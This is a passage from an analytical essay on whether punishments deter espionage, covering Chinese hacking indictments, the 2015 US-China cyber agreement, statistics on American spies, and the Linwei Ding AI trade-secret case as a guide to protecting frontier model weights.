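Bin Oslan and Johnson suggest that Xu crossed the limit by being too greedy and sloppy. The United States tried him but did not break off relations with China, and Chinese espionage continued. The model leaves out intermediate responses like this, which include most expulsions.

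They also argue that a state does better by punishing every officer it detects than by punishing only those who go too far. The draft's algebra does not support this. Punishing everyone takes the same share of the gains from cautious officers as from reckless ones, so it gives nobody a reason to be cautious. The formula for the punishment needed to produce restraint is

*α*/*δ* − (1 − *α*).

When *α* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.9, the result is about −0.16, which would be a reward. In the model, punishing only officers who exceed the limit does encourage restraint, because officers can avoid the penalty by staying below the limit.

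Governments also tolerate spies for a reason the model omits. When Gordievsky defected in 1985, Denmark's security service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers from Copenhagen. The government let them stay because it preferred watching officers it knew to searching for their replacements.

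## Indicting hackers abroad and the 2015 US-China agreement

Hackers can steal a company's designs without leaving their own country, so the victim's government has nobody to arrest or expel. In May 2014 the United States charged some of them anyway. A grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, over the hacking of five companies and a trade union. The United States had never before brought criminal charges against known state officials for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes the alleged thefts:

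| Victim | Dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear power plants there | Designs for pipes and their supports; executives' emails |
| SolarWorld | Trade dispute over cheap solar panels | Thousands of files on costs, production and legal advice |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers |
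| Allegheny Technologies | Joint venture and trade dispute with a state company | Login details of almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Emails about the union's strategy |
| Alcoa | New partnership with a state company | Thousands of emails and attachments |

Only the Westinghouse designs come close to strategic technology, and Westinghouse was already negotiating to transfer some technology to its Chinese customer. Most of the other material would have helped a Chinese company in a negotiation or a lawsuit.

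Each officer faced 31 counts, including one of economic espionage, with maximum prison terms that add up to 227 years. None of the five has stood trial. As long as they stay in China, *p* is close to zero, so the length of the possible sentence hardly matters.

Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that Beijing summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubted that prosecutors could prove the charges in court without revealing a lot about how the United States spied on the Chinese government. Prosecutors had faced the same problem with the Venona telegrams, but this time they did not have to choose between proving their case and protecting intelligence methods, because the defendants were absent.

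### Su Bin

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped hackers steal American aircraft data, could be arrested because he also lived and worked in Canada. He owned a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses, and his industry contacts helped him choose targets.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes how Su worked with two Chinese military officers. Su told them which companies to attack. After one of the officers broke in, he sent Su lists of the files he could see, and Su marked the ones worth taking. Su narrowed one 1,467-page list to 146 files and folders. He also translated stolen documents into Chinese and helped write reports on their value for Chinese military intelligence.

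The group stole a flight test plan for the F-35 fighter and a presentation on the F-22's missile launcher. One of the officers claimed to have 85,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* puts the total taken from Boeing at more than 630,000 files.

Canadian police arrested Su in the summer of 2014. He agreed to go to the United States in February 2016 and pleaded guilty the next month to a conspiracy charge with a five-year maximum. Prosecutors asked for 57 months and his lawyers for 30. The judge gave him 46, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Noshir Gowadia had received a sentence more than eight times as long for helping China with one missile.

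As in other trade-secret cases, the recommended sentence depended on the financial loss. Prosecutors based the loss on the cost of writing only seven C-17 manuals, which they estimated at $1.5 million to $1.9 million. The F-35 test plan had taken nearly 60,000 hours of skilled work, which would have cost about $12 million at the $200 an hour that prosecutors used for the manuals.

In August 2014, after Canada arrested Su, China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a coffee house near the North Korean border, and accused them of spying. Guy Saint-Jacques, Canada's ambassador at the time, told the BBC's Jessica Murphy in *Kevin and Julia Garratt on their experience as detainees in China* that the detentions were clearly retaliation, which China denied. He said Chinese officials never openly proposed a swap but made it obvious what they wanted. They seemed surprised when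 Su made a deal with the Americans, which left Canada with nobody to trade. China released Kevin Garratt in September 2016, after 775 days.

### The sanctions threat and the agreement

The 2014 indictment threatened five officers, while sanctions could also hurt the Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for serious hacking, including stealing trade secrets for commercial gain. At the end of August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Fortune (2015) relayed a newspaper report that officials were preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals.

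Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September. Both governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and to help with each other's investigations of malicious hacking. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama asking whether actions would follow the words. He kept the option of sanctions, but by mid-October the Treasury had not used the new order against anyone.

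Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) point out in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that China appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between hacking for national security and hacking for commercial benefit. That was a real concession, but the distinction limited what the agreement could protect. China could steal a fighter design for its air force without breaking its promise. Many technologies, including AI model weights, have both civilian and military uses, so a thief could often claim a permitted purpose.

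### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence that Chinese hacking had fallen is *Redline Drawn*, a report that the American security company FireEye published in June 2016. It drew on FireEye's investigations and its monitoring of customers' networks since early 2013. FireEye counted an intrusion only when hackers had entered a network. Its analysts linked intrusions to China through evidence such as the hackers' tools, working hours and language settings. They found 262 intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups, and 182 of the intrusions were on American networks.

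FireEye's count of how many of these intrusions were active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

FireEye's count covered mainly its own customers' networks. Its figures for early 2016 were probably too low, because hackers can go unnoticed for months. But late discovery probably doesn't explain the fall that began in mid-2014, since investigators had had almost two years to find intrusions from that period. The count also gave the theft of an aircraft design the same weight as the theft of a few passwords.

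Hackers remained interested in strategic technology after the agreement. In the spring of 2016, FireEye found Chinese groups inside four companies that made chips or the chemicals used to make them, though it saw no data leave their networks. Another group had collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, and yet another had prepared to remove files about American military projects from a European consultancy.

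### Why intrusions fell

The agreement came more than a year too late to have started the decline. The indictment and Su's arrest fit the timing much better. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division when prosecutors brought those cases, later wrote that Su's arrest had greatly influenced Chinese thinking. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against foreign hackers, cites his account. But Carlin had championed the charges, so he had reason to credit them.

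Changes inside China around the same time could also have reduced commercial hacking. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control. In February 2014, three months before the indictment, he took charge of a new committee on internet security. He wanted to stop officers from using state resources for their own purposes, which would have reduced commercial hacking even without American pressure. In December 2015 he moved the military's hackers into a new branch of the armed forces, which could also have disrupted their work.

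*Attribution by Indictment*, a legal article, cites Goldsmith's 2016 argument that American accusations aided Xi's campaign. If so, the indictment had an effect because Xi already wanted to discipline these officers, and similar charges might achieve much less against hackers whose work he approved of.

The threat of sanctions cannot explain a fall that began in 2014, but it may explain a further drop just before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that China wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

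Better concealment probably accounts for some of the decline. FireEye saw one group replace its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them in late 2014. Other groups changed nothing. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in methods, though its data would not include a group that had hidden successfully.

Some hackers moved to other targets. Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) quotes Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, who saw a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to have switched from American energy companies to Russian government targets. Work also seems to have moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian service that employed Xu Yanjun. The available evidence can't separate these causes, but a change of targets or agencies is a much weaker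 result than a government deciding to steal less.

### Charges after 2017

By late 2017 American researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets had picked up again. Some thought the ministry had taken over from the PLA. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that intrusions serving China's industrial policy were continuing.

The Justice Department responded with more charges:

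| Charges made public | Defendants | Alleged targets | Alleged period | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Yu Pingan | Three American companies | 2011–2014 | Yu, in Los Angeles |
| November 2017 | Three employees of Boyusec, a security company | Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble | 2011–2017 | None |
| October 2018 | Two ministry officers and eight others | Aerospace companies, for jet-engine designs | 2010–2015 | None |
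| December 2018 | Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, accused of working with the ministry | Companies that manage other firms' computer systems | 2006–2018 | None |

*The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) reports that the United States asked Beijing for help before charging the Boyusec employees and received "no meaningful response". The 2015 agreement had promised timely answers to such requests.

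With the December 2018 charges, the United States for the first time formally accused China of breaking the agreement. Earlier cases had mostly concerned hacking before September 2015 or theft without hacking. Twelve allies also criticised China. But the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, reportedly blocked sanctions because he feared they would derail trade talks. More than three years after Obama's order, the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese company for commercial hacking, so Beijing had good reason to doubt the threat of sanctions.

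The Justice Department kept bringing charges. In July 2021 it accused three ministry officers and a contractor of a campaign whose targets included technology for submersibles and self-driving vehicles. In March 2025 it charged 12 more people, including employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly sold hacked email accounts to government agencies for $10,000 to $75,000 each. That July, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at American request. Prosecutors accused him of stealing COVID-19 research for the ministry. Like Su, he could be arrested because he had left China.

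The charges have not ended the intrusions. The month Xu Zewei was arrested, Microsoft reported that three Chinese groups were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. One of them had specialised in stealing intellectual property since 2012, two years before the first indictment.

### Indictments without arrests

Goldsmith and Williams call the indictments a "magnificent failure" as a deterrent. The charges embarrass a few hackers and restrict their travel, but China gains billions of dollars from the stolen secrets. They also argue that the charges can do harm. China learns something from each indictment about how the United States watches Chinese hackers. When the US government publicises a huge theft and then punishes almost nobody, other countries may conclude that stealing from American companies is safe. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese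 Equifax hackers* similarly criticises the charges over the 2017 theft of personal data from Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

Hinck and Maurer defend the charges but agree that these have not hurt foreign governments enough to stop them from hacking. They found 24 American cases since 2014 against 93 people linked to foreign states, of whom only 6 per cent had been arrested. In the seven Chinese cases, with 24 defendants, they describe only two arrests, those of Su and Yu.

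Hinck and Maurer argue that indictments have smaller benefits. Prosecutors must convince a grand jury and be ready to prove their case at trial, so allies have more reason to believe an indictment than an anonymous official. Details of the hackers' tools help companies defend themselves. An exposed hacker may also be less useful to an intelligence service. Boyusec disbanded within about a month of the charges against its employees, although they could have kept working elsewhere. Hinck and Maurer also think the 2014 charges helped bring about the 2015 agreement. This is plausible, but the threat of sanctions makes it hard to judge how much the charges contributed.

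Some of these benefits conflict with one another. A public indictment warns the hacker not to travel, while a secret one leaves him free to walk into an arrest but does nothing to inform companies or allies. Suppose that *t* is the chance that he visits a country willing to arrest him, *a* the chance that police there catch him, and *C* the cost to him of public exposure and being unable to travel safely. His expected penalty from a public indictment is

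*C* + *t* × *a* × *F*.

With a secret indictment, *C* disappears but *t* is higher. If publicity cuts *t* from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, it removes nine-tenths of the expected prison term. The public charge is the heavier penalty only if losing foreign travel matters more to the hacker than the prison risk he avoids. That may be true of a young contractor who hopes to work abroad. A PLA officer who never expected to leave China has much less to lose, and the companies using what he steals lose nothing unless the government also imposes sanctions.

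## Why the deterrent effect is hard to measure

FireEye could at least count intrusions on its customers' networks month by month, but nobody can count human spies that way. Governments know only about the spies they find, and that number depends on how hard they look as well as on how many there are.

### From attempts to recorded cases

Let *A* be the number of people who try to spy in a year and *d* the share of them whom the authorities eventually identify. The recorded count is then

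*C* = *A* × *d*.

Suppose that 40 people try each year and the authorities identify 15 per cent of them. The government then raises the penalty and hires more investigators. Attempts fall by half, and the share identified doubles:

40 × 0.15 = 6, and 20 × 0.30 = 6.

If a new penalty halved spying attempts from 40 to 20 while the share detected doubled from 15% to 30%, the recorded count would stay at six and the reform would look like a failure. If attempts had stayed at 40 and detection had halved instead, the count would have dropped to three, and the penalty would have looked like a success.

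The Venona telegrams suggest that recorded cases can be a small share of all espionage. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reports that the telegrams contain cover names for some 350 Americans who helped Soviet intelligence. American courts convicted only a handful of people of espionage in the 1950s.

#### Delay

Many spies are counted only years after they start. Of the 209 Americans in Herbig's 2017 study, 36 were arrested or exposed at least ten years after they began spying. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who worked for the CIA, began spying for China in 1952 and was not arrested until 1985. Eighteen people in the study had begun by the end of 2001 but were exposed only later, so anyone who assessed a law in 2002 would have missed them.

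Espionage in recent years tends to be undercounted. Herbig welcomes the fall in long spying careers. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because the data end in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and the most careful recent spies may still be at work.

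#### Secrecy

Governments also keep some cases they know about out of court. In 1954 the CIA and the Justice Department secretly agreed that the CIA alone would decide whether to refer its own employees for prosecution. The agencies feared that trials would reveal secrets and provoke retaliation, so they preferred to remove spies quietly.

President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and the next year President Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, began pressing for trials. In 1978 the government prosecuted William Kampiles, a former CIA trainee who had sold the manual for a spy satellite for $3,000. His trial tested ways of showing secret evidence only to the judge, lawyers and jury. Congress then passed two laws that made such cases easier to investigate and try. Arrests rose to 62 in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff consider changes in prosecution policy the main reason for the apparent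 peaks and troughs in American espionage.

Outsiders cannot easily estimate *d* to correct for this, because the authorities conceal how they find spies. Herbig warns that public accounts of detection may be vague or even doctored.

#### Small numbers

Even a complete record would contain few cases. Suppose that a country finds three new spies a year and that a harsher law cuts the number by a quarter. Over ten years before the law and ten years after it, one would expect 30 cases and then 22.5. If the cases are independent of one another, the typical random error in the difference is

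√(30 + 22.5) ≈ 7.2,

which is almost as large as the difference of 7.5. For the effect to be twice the random error, researchers would need about 37 years of data on each side of the change. The Soviet Union collapsed in less time than that.

#### Definitions

The Cato Institute, an American think tank, counted 1,485 people convicted of spying or related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Herbig lists 67 who began spying between 1990 and 2015. Cato's count includes foreigners and people who stole purely commercial secrets. About 55 per cent of the people Cato counted had broken the arms-export law, and Cato acknowledges that many of them were probably not spies.

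Definitions also change within a single study. Classic espionage accounts for 95 per cent of Herbig's cases from the 1980s but 78 per cent of the later ones, because prosecutors increasingly charged leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls. A wider definition adds cases even if no more people are spying.

#### Penalties that follow a surge

Legislators tend to raise penalties when spying seems to be increasing. EBSCO's *Espionage and Sabotage Act of 1954* describes that law as a response to fears of communism and Soviet influence. In a Senate speech, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991*, Specter (1989) called for a death penalty partly because espionage cases had risen so much between 1975 and 1985. Harsh laws therefore coincide with high case counts, which could make the laws seem ineffective.

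It is also a mistake to credit the law when spying declines. The number of Americans known to be spying peaked at 35 in 1985, the year Congress allowed military courts to impose the death penalty for espionage. But the Defense Department cut the number of security clearances from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000, so fewer people had secrets to sell. The Soviet Union, which had bought such secrets, also dissolved in 1991.

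### Herbig's three groups

Herbig divides the 209 Americans by when they began. The percentages below leave out people for whom the information is missing.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known offenders who began | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Average per year | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Life sentence | 17% | 8% | 6% |
| Prison term under five years | 12% | 21% | 42% |
| No prison term | 22% | 8% | 4% |
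| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

The record could be used to argue for or against long sentences. In the 1980s, the share of life terms was half what it had been, and the number of new spies per year more than tripled. After 1989, sentences became shorter still, but the number of new spies fell by almost two-thirds.

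Both arguments rely on the wrong order of events. The table groups offenders by when they began spying, but courts sometimes sentenced them much later. John Walker's life sentence is in the 1947–1979 column because he began spying in the 1960s, but nobody could have known about it before 1985. People deciding in 1980 whether to spy could respond only to sentences already imposed.

The offenders also got older. More than half of those who began spying in the 1980s were under 30, compared with only 16 per cent of those who began after 1989. Many of the young offenders of the 1980s were servicemen who tried to sell something and quickly failed. Some of the later offenders received shorter terms because prosecutors used lesser charges, so the average sentence could fall even if judges treated classic spies as harshly as before.

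Offenders also became more likely to receive a prison term as terms became shorter. In the earliest group, 22 per cent received no prison term, partly because some fled abroad or killed themselves before trial, compared with 4 per cent in the latest group. The later fall in spying could therefore reflect more certain punishment, but it could also reflect the loss of the main recipient of the secrets. The Soviet Union and its allies were the intended or actual recipients in 66 per cent of attempts by the 1980s group and in only 13 per cent after that.

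### Which offenders weigh penalties

People who spy for money come closest to the offender in Becker's model, who compares the gain with the expected penalty. Many of them seem to have judged badly, since most known offenders who began after 1989 earned nothing and none is known to have made $1 million. But poor earnings do not prove that they ignored the odds. Of the 94 people in the whole study who received no payment, the authorities stopped 46 before they delivered anything, and some of those had presumably expected to be paid well.

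Pressing personal troubles may have mattered more than a distant prison term. A third of the 209 were struggling with debt. Herbig and Wiskoff studied an earlier list of 150 spies and found that a quarter had gone through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Someone who needs money next month may care little whether a possible sentence ten years away is for 15 years or 30.

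Offenders with divided loyalties, who put another country or cause ahead of the United States, were almost as common in the latest group as those who spied mainly for money. Twenty-four people in the study acted from ideology or divided loyalty and sought no payment. A longer sentence still gives such people more to lose by spying, but officials cannot tell how long it must be to deter them, because there is no financial gain to compare it with.

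How offenders made contact suggests that many gave little thought to detection. Among those who began after 1989, 23 per cent approached a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to approach. Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in every period. Some of those who approached embassies may have trusted their luck, and others may not have known the risk.

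Interviews could in principle settle what offenders were thinking, but Project Slammer's long interviews are limited evidence. Herbig and Wiskoff report that interviewers asked different prisoners different questions, under different conditions and without clear definitions. The interviews' main gap, which Herbig's list shares, is that they leave out anyone whom the penalties deterred.

### The American death penalty as a natural experiment

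Changes in the law can sometimes stand in for an experiment, if they alter the penalty while other conditions stay the same. The American death penalty for peacetime espionage has changed four times:

- In September 1954 Congress introduced it.
- In June 1972 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Furman v. Georgia* made it unenforceable, because existing procedures gave judges and juries too much discretion.
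- In 1985 Congress enacted a new version for the armed forces.
- In September 1994 Congress restored it for civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Capital Offenses* (2016) explains that Congress had already revived capital punishment for air piracy and some drug-related killings.

The following rates are for the people on Herbig's list, grouped by the year they began spying. The earliest period excludes one man who started in 1942.

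| Period | Death penalty for peacetime espionage | Known offenders who began | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1954 | None until the last months | 9 | 1.1 |
| 1955–1971 | In force | 30 | 1.8 |
| 1972–1985 | Unenforceable for most of the period | 79 | 5.6 |
| 1986–1994 | Armed forces only, until late 1994 | 41 | 4.6 |
| 1995–2015 | In force for the gravest cases | 49 | 2.3 |

The rate roughly tripled when the penalty lapsed and fell after it returned, as we would expect if the penalty deterred spies, but better recording could produce much of the same pattern. The CIA and the Justice Department made their secret agreement in 1954, the year the penalty began, so some spies from the years that followed may never have entered the record. The government then started prosecuting more spies five years after the penalty lapsed.

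It is also doubtful that potential spies noticed the changes. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* show that the death penalty stayed in the statute's text after 1972, so an engineer who looked it up in 1975 would still have found it. A federal appeals court held this penalty unconstitutional in 1984, in James Harper's case, according to a later ruling excerpted by the legal research service Alexi. Even in 1965, an engineer who checked court records would have found no executions for espionage since the Rosenbergs.

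The 1985 change allows a better comparison because it newly exposed service members, but not civilians, to a death penalty. From 1980 to 1985, 21 service members and 30 civilians on Herbig's list began spying. In the next six years, 16 of each did. The number of new spies fell by 24 per cent among service members and 47 per cent among civilians, the opposite of what a deterrent effect would produce. With numbers this small, chance could easily account for the gap. Both groups had also just seen John Walker's arrest, and civilians may have responded more strongly to it.

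The 1994 law is even harder to test. It allows the death penalty only for spying that led to the killing of an American agent or directly concerned the most sensitive military secrets, including nuclear weapons, military satellites and major weapons systems. Researchers could compare thefts of those secrets with other thefts before and after 1994, but Herbig's list does not sort offenders that way. Congress also passed the law less than seven months after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, when every agency had new reason to look harder for spies.

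### The disputes of 1985 and 2026

Walker's plea bargain started an argument that the evidence still cannot settle. In return for his cooperation, Walker received a life sentence and his son Michael received 25 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Certainty of punishment may deter spies more than stiff sentences* reports that Paul Kamenar, who ran the Washington Legal Foundation, wanted life without parole or the death penalty. He complained that a spy could write his memoirs in prison and be free within ten years. The navy secretary, John Lehman, accused the Justice Department of treating espionage as "just another white-collar crime", but retracted his comments after the defence secretary rebuked him.

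Jack Gibbs, a deterrence theorist at Vanderbilt University, replied that researchers had never found that executions or long prison terms had a significant effect. He called harsher penalties "a cheap way of deterring crime" and recommended spending the money on investigators instead. Gibbs had the better evidence, but it came from ordinary crime. California's later experience with very long sentences also suggests that "never" was too strong. Kamenar's account of how a greedy spy might think was plausible, but he didn't show that any spy had reasoned that way.

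The plea bargain also complicates the choice between severe punishment and certain punishment. Walker agreed to testify against Jerry Whitworth, the alleged fourth member of his ring, if prosecutors asked. A government that insists on the maximum penalty has less to offer in exchange for such testimony, and may convict fewer of the spy's accomplices.

Israel is now having a similar argument about people who spy for Iran. In *Betrayal Pays* (Israel Hayom, 2026), Oded Ailam, a former Mossad counterterrorism chief, calls for a minimum sentence of 20 years for serious espionage. He cites a young man who was sentenced to three years after prosecutors asked for seven, and who would probably serve about two. Ailam argues that such sentences make betrayal a manageable risk.

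He may be right about some recruits, but he gives no evidence that any of them knew what sentences earlier spies had received. When he wrote, the authorities had uncovered roughly 34 Iranian spies, which could mean that sentences were too light, that Iran was recruiting harder or that Israeli investigators were doing well. If parliament adopted the minimum sentence during such a surge, a later fall in cases would be as hard to interpret as the American fall after 1985.

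### Comparing the cases

Exposed espionage can harm the state behind it as well as the agent, so penalties for agents are only part of the comparison. Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, examined 174 exposed operations. Relations with the target country suffered major damage in 10 cases, moderate damage in 16, and minor or negligible damage in the other 148 (85 per cent). Violence, sabotage and political interference tended to harm the spying state more than ordinary collection did, so stealing a design is one of the safer operations for an intelligence service.

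Taylor could study only publicised cases, and he warns that governments often settle disputes privately or ignore them. He also finds that serious disputes attract publicity, so the true share of exposures with serious consequences is probably even lower than among the cases he studied.

| Case | Severity | Certainty | Who was punished | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic spies, 1946–1953 | 10 years to death | Low; several never stood trial | Agents and couriers | Moscow turned to paid and blackmailed agents |
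| Farewell expulsions, from 1983 | Expulsion | High for officers in the files | Mostly officers | The KGB replaced them |
| Soviet executions, 1960–1988 | Death | Low until someone betrayed the agent | Agents | Volunteers kept coming |
| American weapons secrets, from 1977 | A few years to life | High in stings, otherwise uneven | Mostly agents | New attempts continued |
| US Economic Espionage Act, from 1996 | Often two years or less | Low; few prosecutions | Mostly employees | Theft continued |
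| Export ban on Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Loss of essential equipment | Immediate | The company that wanted the secrets | Its plans for mass production stalled |
| Taiwanese and South Korean chip laws, 2020s | Up to 12 years in Taiwan; 18 recommended in South Korea | Rising police effort in South Korea | Mostly engineers | Recorded cases rose |
| Japan and Austria before reform | Light, with legal gaps | Low | A few local sources | Both kept their reputation for spying |
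| British expulsions, 1971 | Expulsion, with limits on replacements | High for known officers | Officers | Moscow stopped using most of its agents there for several years |
| Charges against Chinese hackers, from 2014 | Decades on paper | Close to zero in China | Very few people | Intrusions fell, then recovered |
| Exposed operations, 1985–2020 | Serious in 26 of 174 | Unknown | The spying state | Relations usually recovered quickly |

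The clearest effects came in Britain in 1971 and at Fujian Jinhua. In both cases the penalty took away something the offender needed, officers in the first and equipment in the second, and observers could see the result without knowing how many people had considered spying. This makes incapacitation easier to measure than deterrence, so its prominence in the table does not prove that it is more effective.

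The table also cannot separate the effect of a punishment's severity from the effect of its certainty, since the two often go together. Where a row says "new attempts continued", the law could still have prevented half of the attempts that would otherwise have been made.

### Data that would allow a better test

Researchers would need a list of every identified case, including secret ones, with the dates when the spying began and when the authorities discovered it. They could then correct for delays in discovery. If half of past spies were discovered within five years, for example, researchers would roughly double the count of known spies who began five years ago. They would also need one fixed definition of espionage and a yearly figure for how many people had access to secrets.

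Foreign intelligence services' files would reveal attempts that failed. Some Soviet records of requests and payments have already become available through Vetrov and others. If a harsh sentence frightens potential agents, recruiters should then report more refusals or pay more for similar material. The change should be larger in the country that raised its penalties than in its neighbours. Counts of the approaches that employees report would also help, although Herbig notes that people with clearances very rarely report even colleagues' suspicious behaviour.

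Governments could also survey cleared employees anonymously, asking how likely they think a spy is to be caught and what sentence they would expect. If few of them noticed when the law changed, the change could hardly have deterred them.

A randomised trial would be the most direct test. An agency could brief some employees on long prison terms and others on how investigators find spies, then have undercover officers approach members of both groups. Every employee would face the same law and investigators, so a difference between the groups in how many reported the approach would show which briefing had more effect.

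## What the record means for protecting frontier AI weights

The case of Linwei Ding is the closest so far to a theft of frontier AI weights. Ding, a former Google engineer, copied documents about the computer systems that train large AI models, but not the models themselves. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

### How Ding copied Google's files

The Wire China reconstructs the theft from the trial evidence. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup looking for a chief technology officer, and he made his first large upload the same month. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and sent them to a personal account. By spring 2023 he had taken 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges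 in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Pasting the text stripped out the labels that Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files. The software also had to handle about six million uploads and downloads a day. Google didn't notice any of the copying until December 2023, when it found 66 files, a small part of the total. By then Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was in China raising money for it, while an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California. When a Google investigator called him, Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted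 any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

At the end of December 2023, an outsider told Google about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket. If he had left, American courts would probably have been unable to reach him, just as Dutch courts were unable to reach A. Q. Khan.

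That autumn Ding had told an employee that he "won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time", but he went back anyway, for what he meant to be a short visit. He had finished copying the files before he wrote that message, so fear of punishment seems to have influenced where he planned to live more than whether he took them.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

The jury found Ding guilty on 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the theft did not have to be sponsored by a foreign government to count as economic espionage, as Courthouse News reported. But he thought the evidence that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government was too weak, mainly because of its timing.

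Prosecutors charged Ding with theft for the copying he did between May 2022 and April 2023. Their best evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from the following autumn, when Ding discussed an investment of 10 million yuan with a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state bodies as possible customers and applied to a government talent programme. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that he had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023 as part of the same crime. Chhabria said they had never told the jury that the download was a theft.

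On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. In his view, Ding had by late 2023 merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

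The ruling matters for model weights because a thief can copy them first and look for a buyer later. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the copying alone would not be economic espionage unless the thief already had a foreign government in mind. Prosecutors could still bring that charge if the thief later gave the weights to a foreign government, but by then that government would have them.

### A year less a day

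On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Ding could also lose his right to live in the United States because of the conviction.

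Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

The sentence was fairly typical for an engineer who steals from a technology company. Peter Kim received eight months for consulting Broadcom's secrets while working for a Chinese startup, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for stealing from Google's self-driving car project, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him five months later, before he had gone to prison.

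The documents Ding took may also have done little damage. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

#### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that lets the government act against foreign companies without a criminal trial. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm, had given Zhisuan seed money for a 7 per cent stake. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) explains that the government treated this investment as significant support connected to the theft, but did not find that MiraclePlus itself had taken Google's files.

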